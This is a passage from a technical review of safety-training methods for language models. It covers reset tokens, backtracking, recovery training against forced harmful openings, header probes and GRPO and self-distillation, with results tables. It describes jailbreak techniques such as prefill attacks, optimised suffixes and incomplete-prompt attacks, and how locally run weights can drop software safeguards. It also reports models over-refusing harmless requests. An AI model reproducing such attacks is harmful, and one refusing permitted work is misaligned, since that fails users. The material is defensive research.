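Without resets, Llama failed nearly three times as often under sampling as under greedy decoding. With resets, sampling raised its failure rate by only 1.3 percentage points, so for a single answer its safety came close to not depending on the decoding strategy. With ten tries, the reset model still failed on about one request in six, which Zhang and colleagues call far from what users expect. Llama Guard 2 labelled both the training data and the test answers, so the models may have learned some of its quirks along with what counts as harmful.

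General ability changed little. On the MT-Bench conversation test, Gemma's score fell from 5.20 to 4.96 and Llama's rose from 6.68 to 7.12. Many of the resets were probably unnecessary, since Llama reset on half the harmful requests, while the version without resets answered only 5.2% of them harmfully. On these requests, users waited about a second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced about 12% less usable text per second. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of the delay with almost no loss of safety. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

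The main limitation of resets is that they depend on the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that an outsider can't insert the reset token or change its probability. A provider can enforce this on a hosted service, though it has to delay the text briefly if it streams answers. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can keep the text that the software was meant to delete. Training on ordinary recovery examples doesn't depend on this software, because the model itself stops writing the harmful answer.

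### Deleting only the harmful part

Starting again discards useful text when only one sentence in a long answer is harmful. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking for Safety*, trained models to mark the harmful passage, repeat it and write a replacement. On forced harmful openings from HEx-PHI, under greedy decoding, attacks succeeded 5.0% to 6.3% of the time against four Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models trained this way, compared with 61.0% to 77.0% against the ordinary instruction-tuned versions.

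A year later, the same group reported problems with this method in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026). When they trained a model on data made in the 2025 way, a judge preferred its answers to a standard model's only 28.2% of the time, which they blamed on generic, low-quality training answers. In the new version, the model being trained first writes a good answer, and a harmful passage is then inserted into it. The correct continuation is therefore already known and in the model's own style, and the win rate rose to 49.4%. The model now corrects itself by writing a command to delete the last X tokens instead of repeating the harmful passage, which saves about 70 tokens per correction.

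After supervised training on these examples, the attack success rate on plainly harmful requests was still 14% to 17%. Reinforcement learning with feedback on the model's own answers cut it to 1% or 2%. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models, training them to recover from their own unsafe reasoning.

Sel and colleagues also ran the varied-decoding test. They report that the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 5.0% after the supervised stage and to 3.7% after reinforcement learning. On MaliciousInstruct, it fell from 84.3% to 1.0% after either stage. But both starting figures are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Sel and colleagues' other experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3. If the starting figures come from the older paper, the comparison is between different models and the size of the improvement is unknown.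 The low final rates are still encouraging.

Blocking the deletion commands in the fully trained model raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 1% to 18%, not far below the instruction-tuned model's 24%. Most of the measured safety therefore came from the model deleting and correcting harmful text rather than avoiding it in the first place.

### A constant added to the log-odds

These experiments show that models can learn to recover, but not how strong the training has to be. Young derives the required strength for an idealised model, using an objective that adds a recovery penalty to the usual terms for expected harm and KL divergence from the base model. The penalty is computed on harmful openings sampled from an outside distribution Q. At each position, it increases with the probability the model gives to anything other than a recovery token, meaning a word that can start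 a refusal, such as "Sorry".

Consider one opening after which the answer's harm no longer depends on the next token, so that the ordinary harm term has no effect. Let p₀ be the total probability that the base model gives to recovery tokens there, and p the probability after training. If the penalty has strength b, the model should minimise

b · (1 − p) + KL(π ‖ q)

over its possible next-token distributions π, with q the base model's distribution. For any chosen p, the cheapest way to get there is to scale all recovery tokens by one factor and all other tokens by another. Any other change would add KL divergence without improving recovery. The divergence then depends only on the two totals:

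p · log(p / p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

Setting the derivative of the whole expression with respect to p to zero gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + b

The left side is the log-odds of recovery, so the penalty adds b to the base model's log-odds. If p₀ = 1%, the base log-odds are −4.6, and a penalty of 5 raises them to 0.4, or a recovery probability of about 60%.

| Base model's chance of recovery | With a penalty of 5 | With a penalty of 10 |
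| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 94.3% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 60.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

A penalty that is large enough for one opening can be nearly useless for another. If the base model's chance of recovering is one in a million, a penalty of 13.8 raises it only to 50%. Young also lets the penalty shrink with position t, using b = μγᵗ⁻¹ with γ at most 1. This limits the total departure from the base model but weakens recovery later in the answer.

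Qi and colleagues' results fit the idea of a constant shift surprisingly well. Their training raised the log-odds of avoiding a harmful answer by 3.2, 3.6, 3.6 and 3.3 after 5, 10, 20 and 40 forced tokens, respectively. The match is only suggestive, because these figures are averages over whole answers and training started from a chat model.

Practical methods also use a different loss from Young's. If p is the probability that the model recovers from a harmful opening, the gradient of Young's penalty with respect to the log-odds of recovery has magnitude b · p(1 − p). When p is 1% and b = 5, this is about 0.05. The "sorry" term in Decoupled Refusal Training minimises −log p, so its gradient has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.99 at the same p and largest for openings from which the model is least likely to recover. The best solution to Young's objective may be safe, but a model that almost never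 recovers would start moving towards it slowly during training.

Young derives a guarantee from the log-odds formula. If the base model recovers with at least some minimum probability after the openings in Q, the trained model recovers with at least the probability that the formula gives for that minimum. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best solution and that the model can adjust its probabilities separately for every opening, which a real network can't do. It also covers only the next token. A sentence that starts with "I" may be a refusal or the start of a harmful answer, so a recovery token doesn't ensure a safe ending.

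The guarantee covers only openings like those in Q. The penalty is averaged over openings from Q, while the KL term is averaged over openings the model generates. As Young notes in an appendix, the effective penalty for an opening is therefore b multiplied by the ratio of its frequency in Q to its frequency in the model's own samples. If Q contains a harmful opening 1,000 times as often as the model would write it, a penalty of 5 acts like one of 5,000. If Q never contains the opening, the multiplier is zero, and the model recovers no more often than its base model did. A real network shares its weights across openings and can generalise beyond Q, as Qi and colleagues' model did with text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the theorem does not establish how far.

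## Does recovery training hold at greater depths and other positions?

Qi and colleagues trained models to recover after harmful openings of 1 to 100 tokens and tested them on forced openings of up to 40 tokens. A model could pass that test by learning to stop whenever its answer is harmful, or merely by learning to refuse after a short harmful passage at the start of an answer. Tests with longer openings and with harmful text in other places help to separate these possibilities. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that forced openings still work on many recent open-weight models, but left the effects of opening length and of harmful text placed after a refusal for later work.

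### Openings of up to 2,500 tokens

Testing recovery at greater depths requires long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write. To get them, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model in *Any-Depth Alignment* until it complied with every request in four test sets, with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then started other models' responses with up to the first 2,500 tokens of each answer and searched the next 50 tokens the models wrote for stock refusal phrases.

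On AdvBench, the refusal rate of chat models without an added defence fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 harmful tokens, and to close to zero after longer openings. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was below 25% after 100 tokens and fell towards 0–15% at greater depths. Zhang and colleagues call that model deeply aligned, but the experiment can't show whether Anthropic trained it on recovery examples.

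Recovery training still helped when harmful openings were much longer than those used in training, but it helped less as they got longer. The recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B-IT refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. After 500 tokens, five times the longest opening in its training, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, while the original model almost never refused. The table compares it with other defences at 500 tokens.

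| Defence for Gemma-2-9B-IT | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens, lowest and highest of four test sets | Over-refusal, XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Separate classifier, Llama-Guard-4-12B | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Separate classifier, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
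| Re-inserted assistant header | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe on the re-inserted header | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The over-refusal figures aren't fully comparable. For the bottom five rows, they count only the harmless requests that the added check flagged. The original model refuses 14.0% of harmless requests without the added check, so the total with the probe wouldn't be 0.4%. The 12.8% for recovery training is ambiguous, because the paper's description of the method implies an increase over the original model, which would make the total about 27%, but its table presents the figure as an ordinary rate.

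Recovery training may have a roughly constant effect as depth increases, even though the refusal rate declines from 90% to an average of 56%. The decline could occur because the original model becomes less likely to refuse. In log-odds, the scale of Young's formula, recovery training raised the refusal rate at 500 tokens by 5.7. The same increase would produce a 90% refusal rate at 100 tokens if the original model refused 3% of the time there, which is plausible because its refusal rate had already fallen below 10% after 25 tokens. The 3% is an assumption and the other figures are averages, so this shows only that a constant effect is possible.

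Zhang and colleagues didn't test Decoupled Refusal Training, which teaches the switch to refusal at every position of a harmful answer. It might work better at greater depths than training on examples that stop at 100 tokens.

### A refusal signal in the middle of an answer

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy does not change the model's weights. In a chat model's conversation template, a few fixed tokens, called the assistant header, mark where the model's turn begins. In ordinary refusal training, every refusal comes directly after this header. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds a new header after the text written so far, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

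On Claude Sonnet 4, an extra assistant turn that imitated the header restored refusal rates to at least 90% across depths. The method was less effective on models with weaker safety training.

The probe in the table is a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state at the new header and stops the answer if that state indicates harm. It needs no new text, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. With the probe, refusal rates stayed close to 100% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens on all the open models tested. The probe's harmful training texts apparently came from the same misaligned GPT model as the test openings, so it may partly detect that model's style. But it also worked when the tested models wrote the harmful text themselves. Against four automated attacks that rework the request, it cut the average success rate on Gemma-2-9B-IT from 76.5% to 2.0%.

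The results suggest that a model can encode the harmfulness of its own text without that information changing what it writes next. Other studies suggest the same. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful requests led to a harmful answer even though the model's internal state had already indicated danger partway through its layers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that researchers could impair harmful generation while leaving refusal intact, and impair refusal while leaving harmful generation intact. If models already encode harmfulness, recovery training has to make that information affect the next token rather than teach the model what harmful text looks like.

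A new header may work simply because it interrupts the text. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) forced Qwen2.5-1.5B to begin an answer agreeably, then replaced its internal state at that point with an average state from harmful requests. The model refused every time, but it also refused every time when the average came from harmless requests. Kwon concludes that the replacement broke the continuation and the model fell back on refusing, so the restored refusals aren't evidence of anything specific to harm.

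The attacks that rework the request partly test this explanation. In those cases the model has already complied at the start of its turn, so starting over would probably not help by itself. Re-inserting the header every 25 tokens still cut the attacks' average success rate from 72.0% to 7.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though only from 98.0% to 60.0% on Ministral-8B. The harmful text already in the answer therefore probably contributes to the refusal. Re-inserting the header so often also gives the model many more chances to refuse, which could account for some of the drop.

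The template can even suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, the internal signal for refusal drops sharply at the template tokens just before the answer. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The probe detected harm almost perfectly, but re-inserting the header produced fewer refusals than it did in better-aligned models.

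Like reset tokens, the header check and the probe depend on the software around the model, so anyone who runs the weights can remove them. They are more useful as evidence about what training could achieve than as a substitute for it.

### Harmful text partway through a refusal

Ordinary recovery examples always put the harmful text first. Lyu and colleagues instead test with harmful text inserted at a random point inside a refusal, and they count any continuation without a stock refusal phrase as harmful.

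This exact situation arises only when someone edits the answer, but models can also drift from refusal to harm without editing. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied a coding model after harmful fine-tuning. Of 68 requests that the model initially showed a strong preference for refusing, 52 still led to harmful continuations.

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the 256 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues and an equal share of harmless instructions. They trained one version only on ordinary refusals, another on recovery examples that all began with 50 harmful tokens, and the third on refusals with the 50 harmful tokens inserted at the worst of 32 positions. The table gives the average percentage of harmful continuations on HEx-PHI over three runs, by the length of the harmful text in the test.

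| Training | Place of harmful text | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | Start of answer | 75.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary refusals | Inside a refusal | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery examples | Start of answer | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Recovery examples | Inside a refusal | 18.4 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
| Worst position | Start of answer | 6.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 |
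| Worst position | Inside a refusal | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

After training on ordinary refusals, it made almost no difference whether the harmful text came first or partway through a refusal. A gap appeared only after training on recovery examples, so it probably reflects what those examples covered rather than recovery being harder mid-refusal. Recovery training still removed more than half of the harm when the harmful text came mid-refusal, but part of what the model learned depended on that text coming first.

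### Choosing the worst of 32 positions

Worst-position training starts from a harmful request, a refusal r and a harmful answer. The procedure draws 32 random positions in the refusal, cuts the refusal off at each one and appends the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer. This gives a set A of 32 unfinished answers, or states. The training then minimises

E( −log π(r | s*) ), where s* is the state s in A with the largest Φ(s)

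so the model learns to begin the refusal again from the state that looks most dangerous. The score of a state is

Φ(s) = H(s) − R(s)

H(s) is the average log-probability per token of the next stretch of the harmful answer. R(s) is the same average for a fresh refusal, using whichever of four stock openings gives the highest value. Averaging per token keeps differences in length from deciding the comparison.

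Suppose that at one position the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of 50% and the best refusal opening 10% per token. The score is then log(0.5 / 0.1), about 1.6. At another position, with 30% and 20%, the score is about 0.4. The procedure trains on the first position and ignores the second. As the model improves, the scores change, and a different position may score highest next time.

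Lyu and colleagues call the framework adversarial safety alignment, after adversarial training, in which a search looks for the inputs a model handles worst and the model then trains on them. This is usually a min-max problem with a single loss, which the search maximises and the training minimises. Here, the search maximises Φ but the training minimises the refusal loss. The state with the highest Φ isn't necessarily the one with the highest loss, although they should often be the same. The search also covers only 32 positions and a single harmful passage per request, so it finds the worst state in a small sample. It still requires scoring 160 continuations for each training example, one harmful and four refusing at each position.

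Harm inside refusals fell to between 2.7% and 5.9%, but it isn't clear that the search caused the drop. Lyu and colleagues report no version trained on randomly chosen positions, and varying the position alone might have produced much of the improvement. The method's advantage also appears on the kind of test it trained for.

Its results on forced openings are more informative. As the paper defines the positions, every training state contained at least one token of a refusal before the harmful text, so the model never trained on a harmful opening. It still handled such openings about as well as the model that was trained on them, within about three percentage points. Learning therefore transferred much better from the middle of an answer to its start than in the other direction. In *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, Park and Kim (2026) report that training on answers with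 simulated disturbances partway through also protected against attacks on the first tokens.

Varying the position did not help with longer harmful openings. Both methods trained on a fixed 50 harmful tokens, and both left about 21% harm after openings of 100. The rise was sharper on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where harm went from 4.2% after 50 tokens to 20.6% after 75 with recovery examples, and from 4.2% to 10.9% with worst-position training. Lyu and colleagues call training on varied lengths, which Qi and colleagues had used, a natural extension.

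The next table shows the range of harm, in per cent, over the same four lengths on the two other models.

| Model | Training | Inside a refusal | Start of answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recovery examples | 18.3–35.3 | 1.3–29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worst position | 1.9–10.4 | 1.6–23.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Recovery examples | 13.2–24.8 | 7.1–22.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Worst position | 0.3–6.6 | 13.8–29.2 |

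The gain inside refusals held on both models, but on Gemma, worst-position training did worse after forced openings at every length, by about five to seven points. A developer would probably want to include the start of the answer among the candidate positions.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, worst-position training also cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%. The comparison was with the original model, so recovery examples alone might have produced some of this drop. Lyu and colleagues report no over-refusal rates, although teaching a model to restart a refusal from so many positions could make it refuse harmless requests.

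### Recovery or recognition?

Experiments with unfinished sentences give the clearest evidence that training can teach surface patterns. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) gave models harmful requests that ended mid-sentence with one of nine kinds of connecting phrase. The models tended to complete the sentence, often harmfully, before refusing. Kim and colleagues then used three of the nine kinds to fine-tune a Llama 3 model to break off and refuse immediately. The model clearly improved on only one of those three. Among the six unseen kinds, it improved on one and became somewhat more vulnerable to most of the others. The same training made Qwen3-4B give more harmful answers.

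Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned distinctive phrases instead of a general idea of harmful continuation. They also blame the conflict between stopping abruptly and writing coherent sentences. That conflict can't fully explain the result, because the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues also often break off mid-sentence, yet they worked far better in that team's own tests. The amount and variety of the training text may matter more.

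Recovery training has carried over to harmful text from a different model, to openings several times longer than the training examples and, in part, to the middle of a refusal. But protection drops substantially when the harmful passage is longer or in a different position, so the models haven't learned to stop whenever their answers are harmful. None of these experiments produced a model whose weights alone keep refusal rates high after thousands of harmful tokens, or one that reliably handles unfamiliar lead-ins. They also didn't test answers that stay harmless for a long time before turning harmful, which give the model no harmful opening or earlier refusal to react to.

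## Does on-policy reinforcement learning cover rare outputs better than offline preference data?

Refusals, preference pairs and recovery examples are usually fixed texts, so they train a model only on the failures that developers thought to include. In on-policy training, the current model answers each request and its answer is graded, so the training can adapt as the model's mistakes change. But a well-trained model rarely writes a harmful answer, and on-policy training can penalize one only after the model has written it.

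### Why fresh samples should help

A fixed preference dataset becomes less representative of the model's outputs as the model changes. In the earlier example with two harmful openings, training on only the first could leave the second with a probability of about 4%. Further passes over the same pairs would still target the first opening, which the model has almost stopped using. An on-policy method would still sample the second opening in about one answer in 25 and could keep lowering its probability.

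Wang and colleagues found that DPO produced the safest models when the training data came from the model's own answers. This came close to testing the question, but they generated all of the datasets before training, so they didn't test answers sampled during training.

### How GRPO grades a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used on-policy method. For each request, the model samples a group of G answers, and a judge or a rule gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. The answer's advantage is

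Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward in the group and s the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change a token's probability, and developers often add a KL penalty.

Suppose a safe answer gets a reward of 1 and a harmful one gets 0, and one answer in a group of 16 is harmful. The mean reward is then 0.94 and the standard deviation 0.24, so the harmful answer gets an advantage of −3.9 and each safe one gets +0.26. If all 16 answers are safe, or all 16 are harmful, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

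### One harmful answer in a thousand

If each answer is safe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out. With harm at 0.1% and 16 answers per request, this is about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups provide no safety signal.

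| Harm per answer | Mixed groups, 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

A run of 200 steps, with 32 harmful requests per step and 16 answers per request, would produce 102,400 answers. About 102 of them would be harmful at a harm rate of 0.1%, and about one at a rate of 0.001%.

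Real requests differ in risk. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that uneven difficulty makes uninformative groups at least as common as the average rate implies. If the 0.1% average failure rate comes from one request in a hundred that fails 10% of the time, only 0.8% of groups contain both failures and successes.

Groups whose responses all get the same reward are common in mathematics training, even though failures there aren't rare. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 59% of 16,882 training steps, with groups of eight, had no variation in reward, and that the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the share peaked at 85%. By the formula above, most groups of 16 are uninformative once the rate of harmful responses falls below about 4.2%.

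Even so, GRPO is no weaker than supervised training on refusals, because dividing by s magnifies the effect of a lone harmful answer. In the two-token model from earlier sections, GRPO's push on the gap between the two scores equals s in any mixed group. When the probability of harm is 0.1%, this push averages 0.0039 over all groups. The supervised loss pushes by only 0.001, but it does so on every refusal. A DPO pair that contains the harmful opening starts with a push of β/2, whatever that opening's probability.

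| Training signal | How often it arrives | Average push, harm at 0.1% | Average push, harm at 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised refusal | Every answer | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | 1.6% or 0.16% of groups | 0.0039 | 0.0004 |
| Fixed DPO pair, β = 0.1 | Every pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Optimisers rescale gradients, so their absolute sizes mean little compared with how they change. As harmful outputs become rarer, the gradients from supervised training and GRPO shrink accordingly, while the gradient from a fixed preference pair doesn't. This gives offline data an advantage, but only for the openings it contains and any others the model generalises to.

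### When every answer is harmful

Reasoning models often have the opposite problem. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with plain GRPO on harmful requests, every response was harmful in half of the groups of eight. These groups gave no training signal, just as a group of perfect refusals would, even though they came from the requests where the models most needed to improve.

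Many developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its output varied. Chen and colleagues show what happens if this bonus and the KL penalty are the only terms left, and every answer within reach is harmful. The best solution then makes each answer's probability proportional to

q(y|x)^α, with α = λ / (λ + η)

where q is the starting model, λ the weight of the KL penalty and η that of the entropy bonus. With equal weights, α is 0.5, and three harmful answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% move to 70%, 22% and 7%. The harm stays and becomes more varied, which Chen and colleagues also saw in training.

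The theorem excludes refusals by assumption. If refusals keep some probability, the bonus makes them more likely too, which could give the model its first success. The same effect is unwelcome in a model that already refuses. In the two-token model, equal weights would raise harm from 0.1% to 3.1% without any reward signal. The model would then produce harmful answers often enough for GRPO to punish them.

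Chen and colleagues' remedy, Beacon, adds a supervised loss on a written safe answer to each harmful request, and also changes the rewards and the KL penalty. Average harm on three test sets fell to about 2% for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 33% and 20% respectively under plain GRPO. The written answers thus provide a training signal toward safe responses that the model's own samples lack, though the other changes may account for part of the drop.

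### Getting more mixed groups

Raising the sampling temperature makes rare openings more common. At temperature 2, harm in the two-token model rises from 0.1% to 3.1%, and the share of groups of 16 that contain both harmful and harmless answers grows from 1.6% to 39%. The developer then has to choose whether to train the distribution at temperature 1 or at temperature 2. Reweighting the samples back to temperature 1 gives each harmful answer a weight of about 0.03, which makes the training signal steadier but no larger on average. Training on the samples without reweighting makes the model safer at temperature 2, but it means also grading the less coherent text that this temperature produces.

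Larger groups help most when failures are fairly common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* reports that doubling the group from four to eight answers raised accuracy on the GSM8K math test from 28.4% to 81.7% under one GRPO variant. When 0.1% of answers are harmful, the same doubling raises the share of groups with both harmful and harmless answers only from 0.4% to 0.8%. For half of the groups to include a harmful answer, each group would need 693 answers.

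Harder requests raise the failure rate itself, so they are usually the better use of computation. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) leaves out requests that the model always passes or always fails. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups of responses that all pass or all fail as they arise during training, although *COPO* (2025) argues that these groups still hold useful information. Discarding them saves time, but a group of refusals can't show that a request is safe. After sixteen refusals in a row, the harm rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. A developer who permanently drops the request may therefore remove some rare failures from training.

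*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) instead adapts the number of answers generated for each problem. In its mathematics experiments, the share of problems for which the model produced no correct answer correlated at −0.86 with performance across checkpoints. This doesn't show that the missing training signal from those problems caused the poor performance, since a weaker model will also fail more problems.

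### AlphaAlign's binary reward

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2025) showed that a very simple reward can be effective. Its prompt template has the model reason about a request's safety before answering. For a harmful request, the model earns a reward if its final answer matches a list of refusal phrases. For a harmless one, it loses reward for refusing and can earn more for an answer of above-average quality. Correct formatting also earns a reward. Each training request needs only a label for whether it is harmful.

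AlphaAlign trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group's mean, so a group of equal rewards can still give a nonzero signal. But once the network predicts a reward of 0.999, a refusal gets an advantage of only 0.001, and the model receives the large penalty only when it samples a harmful response.

Fewer than 200 training steps produced large safety gains in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, attack success fell from 31.6% to 6.4% on the jailbreak requests in WildGuardTest and from 67.7% to 4.6% against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt. The share of harmless CoCoNot requests that the model answered rose from 88.9% to 91.3%, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell from 96.3% to 93.1%. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 8.3 points, while both Qwen models gained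 a few.

The same refusal matcher set the reward and made the first check in the safety tests, so the scores may partly reflect how well the models learned the phrases it matches. Some of the gain could also come from the template, which includes instructions to check for danger and guidance on how to refuse.

### Feedback on every token

GRPO applies one grade to a whole answer. On-policy self-distillation gives feedback at each token by comparing the model with a copy of itself that has read extra instructions. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls its version OPSA. The student, which is the model being trained, answers a request without the extra instructions. The teacher, a frozen copy, sees the same request and answer, plus an instruction to refuse if the request is harmful or to help if it is harmless.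 Training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities along the student's answer.

On-policy distillation addresses part of the problem with rare harm. Its loss compares the student's and teacher's whole distributions at each position, so it can lower the probability of a compliant opening that the student never sampled. This signal still weakens as harm becomes rarer. If the student complies with probability 0.1% and the teacher with 0.001%, the gradient on the compliant token's logit is about 0.001 on every answer (using the KL divergence from teacher to student). Text that would follow the compliant opening gets feedback only when the student writes it.

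The teacher also limits what the student can learn. Fu and colleagues scored 30 candidate instructions by how often each turned a harmful answer from the untrained model into a safe one. Training with an instruction that worked on 11% of requests left 73% of Qwen3-0.6B's HarmBench answers harmful, compared with 5% for an instruction that worked on 77.5%.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EOPSA* that the teacher becomes unreliable once the student has written a long harmful passage. The instruction then comes too late to change the continuation, much as ordinary safety training fails after a forced opening. Their method therefore limits the student's answers to 128 tokens until the teacher can rescue at least 75% of longer ones, which happened at step 50 in one run.

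EOPSA also trains on few tokens. On Qwen3-1.7B, it used about seven per answer instead of about 650. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, but most of those reflected style or grammar, not safety. EOPSA therefore keeps only the positions where the teacher's most likely word signals a turn towards caution or refusal, or where either model's most likely word is about risk. Harmful requests got past the model 16.5% of the time with standard self-distillation, 13.9% with limited answer length, 10.8% with token selection and 8.9% with both.

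### Comparisons with fixed data

No study yet seems to have directly compared PPO or GRPO with offline and online DPO under varied sampling or forced prefixes. The closest studies compare on-policy methods with supervised training on fixed answers, and the broadest of these is by Liu and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, the over-refusal rate, and the average score on reasoning and coding tests.

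| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.6 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 28.6 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 54.8 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| ThinkSafe (fixed, own answers) | 20.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 7.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 29.6 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| GRPO | 16.3 / 13.4 / 60.0 | 4.9 / 7.4 / 71.9 | 14.6 / 8.2 / 65.7 |
| Standard self-distillation | 16.5 / 6.8 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 4.0 / 73.9 | 24.4 / 5.4 / 66.1 |
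| OPSA | 11.3 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 3.3 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 6.6 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 8.9 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 1.9 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 3.9 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

Models trained with each of the on-policy methods complied with fewer harmful requests than models trained with ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, but they also refused more harmless ones. A developer who mainly wants to avoid over-refusal might still choose ThinkSafe's fixed data.

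Chen and colleagues also compared GRPO with ThinkSafe, and on Qwen3-4B they got the opposite result. Harm on HarmBench was 32.6% after GRPO and 9.6% after ThinkSafe, whereas Liu and colleagues report 2.0% and 1.0%. On the two DeepSeek models they tested, GRPO did better, with average harm of 31% and 13%, compared with 39% and 25% for ThinkSafe, though over-refusal on one of them rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. Chen and colleagues' scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B and several baselines are identical to those published by Lee and colleagues, so they probably copied those rows. The gaps between papers are so large that the requests, rewards and settings of a GRPO run must matter at least as much as the choice between GRPO and fixed data.

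Lee and colleagues report that on Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe produced a safer model than GRPO, with similar reasoning ability, in about one-seventh of the time, including data generation.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, retested AlphaAlign alongside other methods on models that don't write long chains of thought. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent, are the following, with harm averaged over four test sets:

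| Training | Harmful | Over-refusal, XSTest | General capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.5 | 5.6 | 43.8 |
| Supervised, fixed safe answers | 8.0 | 18.4 | 38.0 |
| AlphaAlign | 8.0 | 16.0 | 41.1 |
| GRPO, reward based on a written policy | 7.5 | 18.0 | 43.6 |
| Self-distillation from a written policy | 7.0 | 11.2 | 44.6 |

All four methods removed about the same amount of harm, and the pattern was similar on the other two models. They differed in side effects. Supervised training lowered general capability by almost six points, while self-distillation did not lower it at all. If this holds up, on-policy training helps mainly by preserving more of what the model could already do, rather than by finding failures the fixed data miss. Self-distillation is Wu and colleagues' own method, though, and in all of these papers the authors' own method looks best.

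Self-distillation can also have large side effects. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher copy of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B a set of safety principles. The trained model's answers became short and overcautious, and their helpfulness win rate against the original model fell from 50% to 25%. GRPO kept the win rate at 51%, but on another test, VLGuard, it lowered the score for safely complying with requests from 95 to 52, while self-distillation kept that score at 97. One helpfulness test is therefore not enough to compare the two methods.

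### Fresh samples, loss or density?

Unlike ThinkSafe, OPSA draws new answers during training and compares whole distributions at each token. Averaged over five models, OPSA had 4.7 points less harm, 2.9 points less over-refusal and a reasoning score 3.0 points higher. Fu and colleagues credit on-policy supervision, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the new answers from that of the loss.

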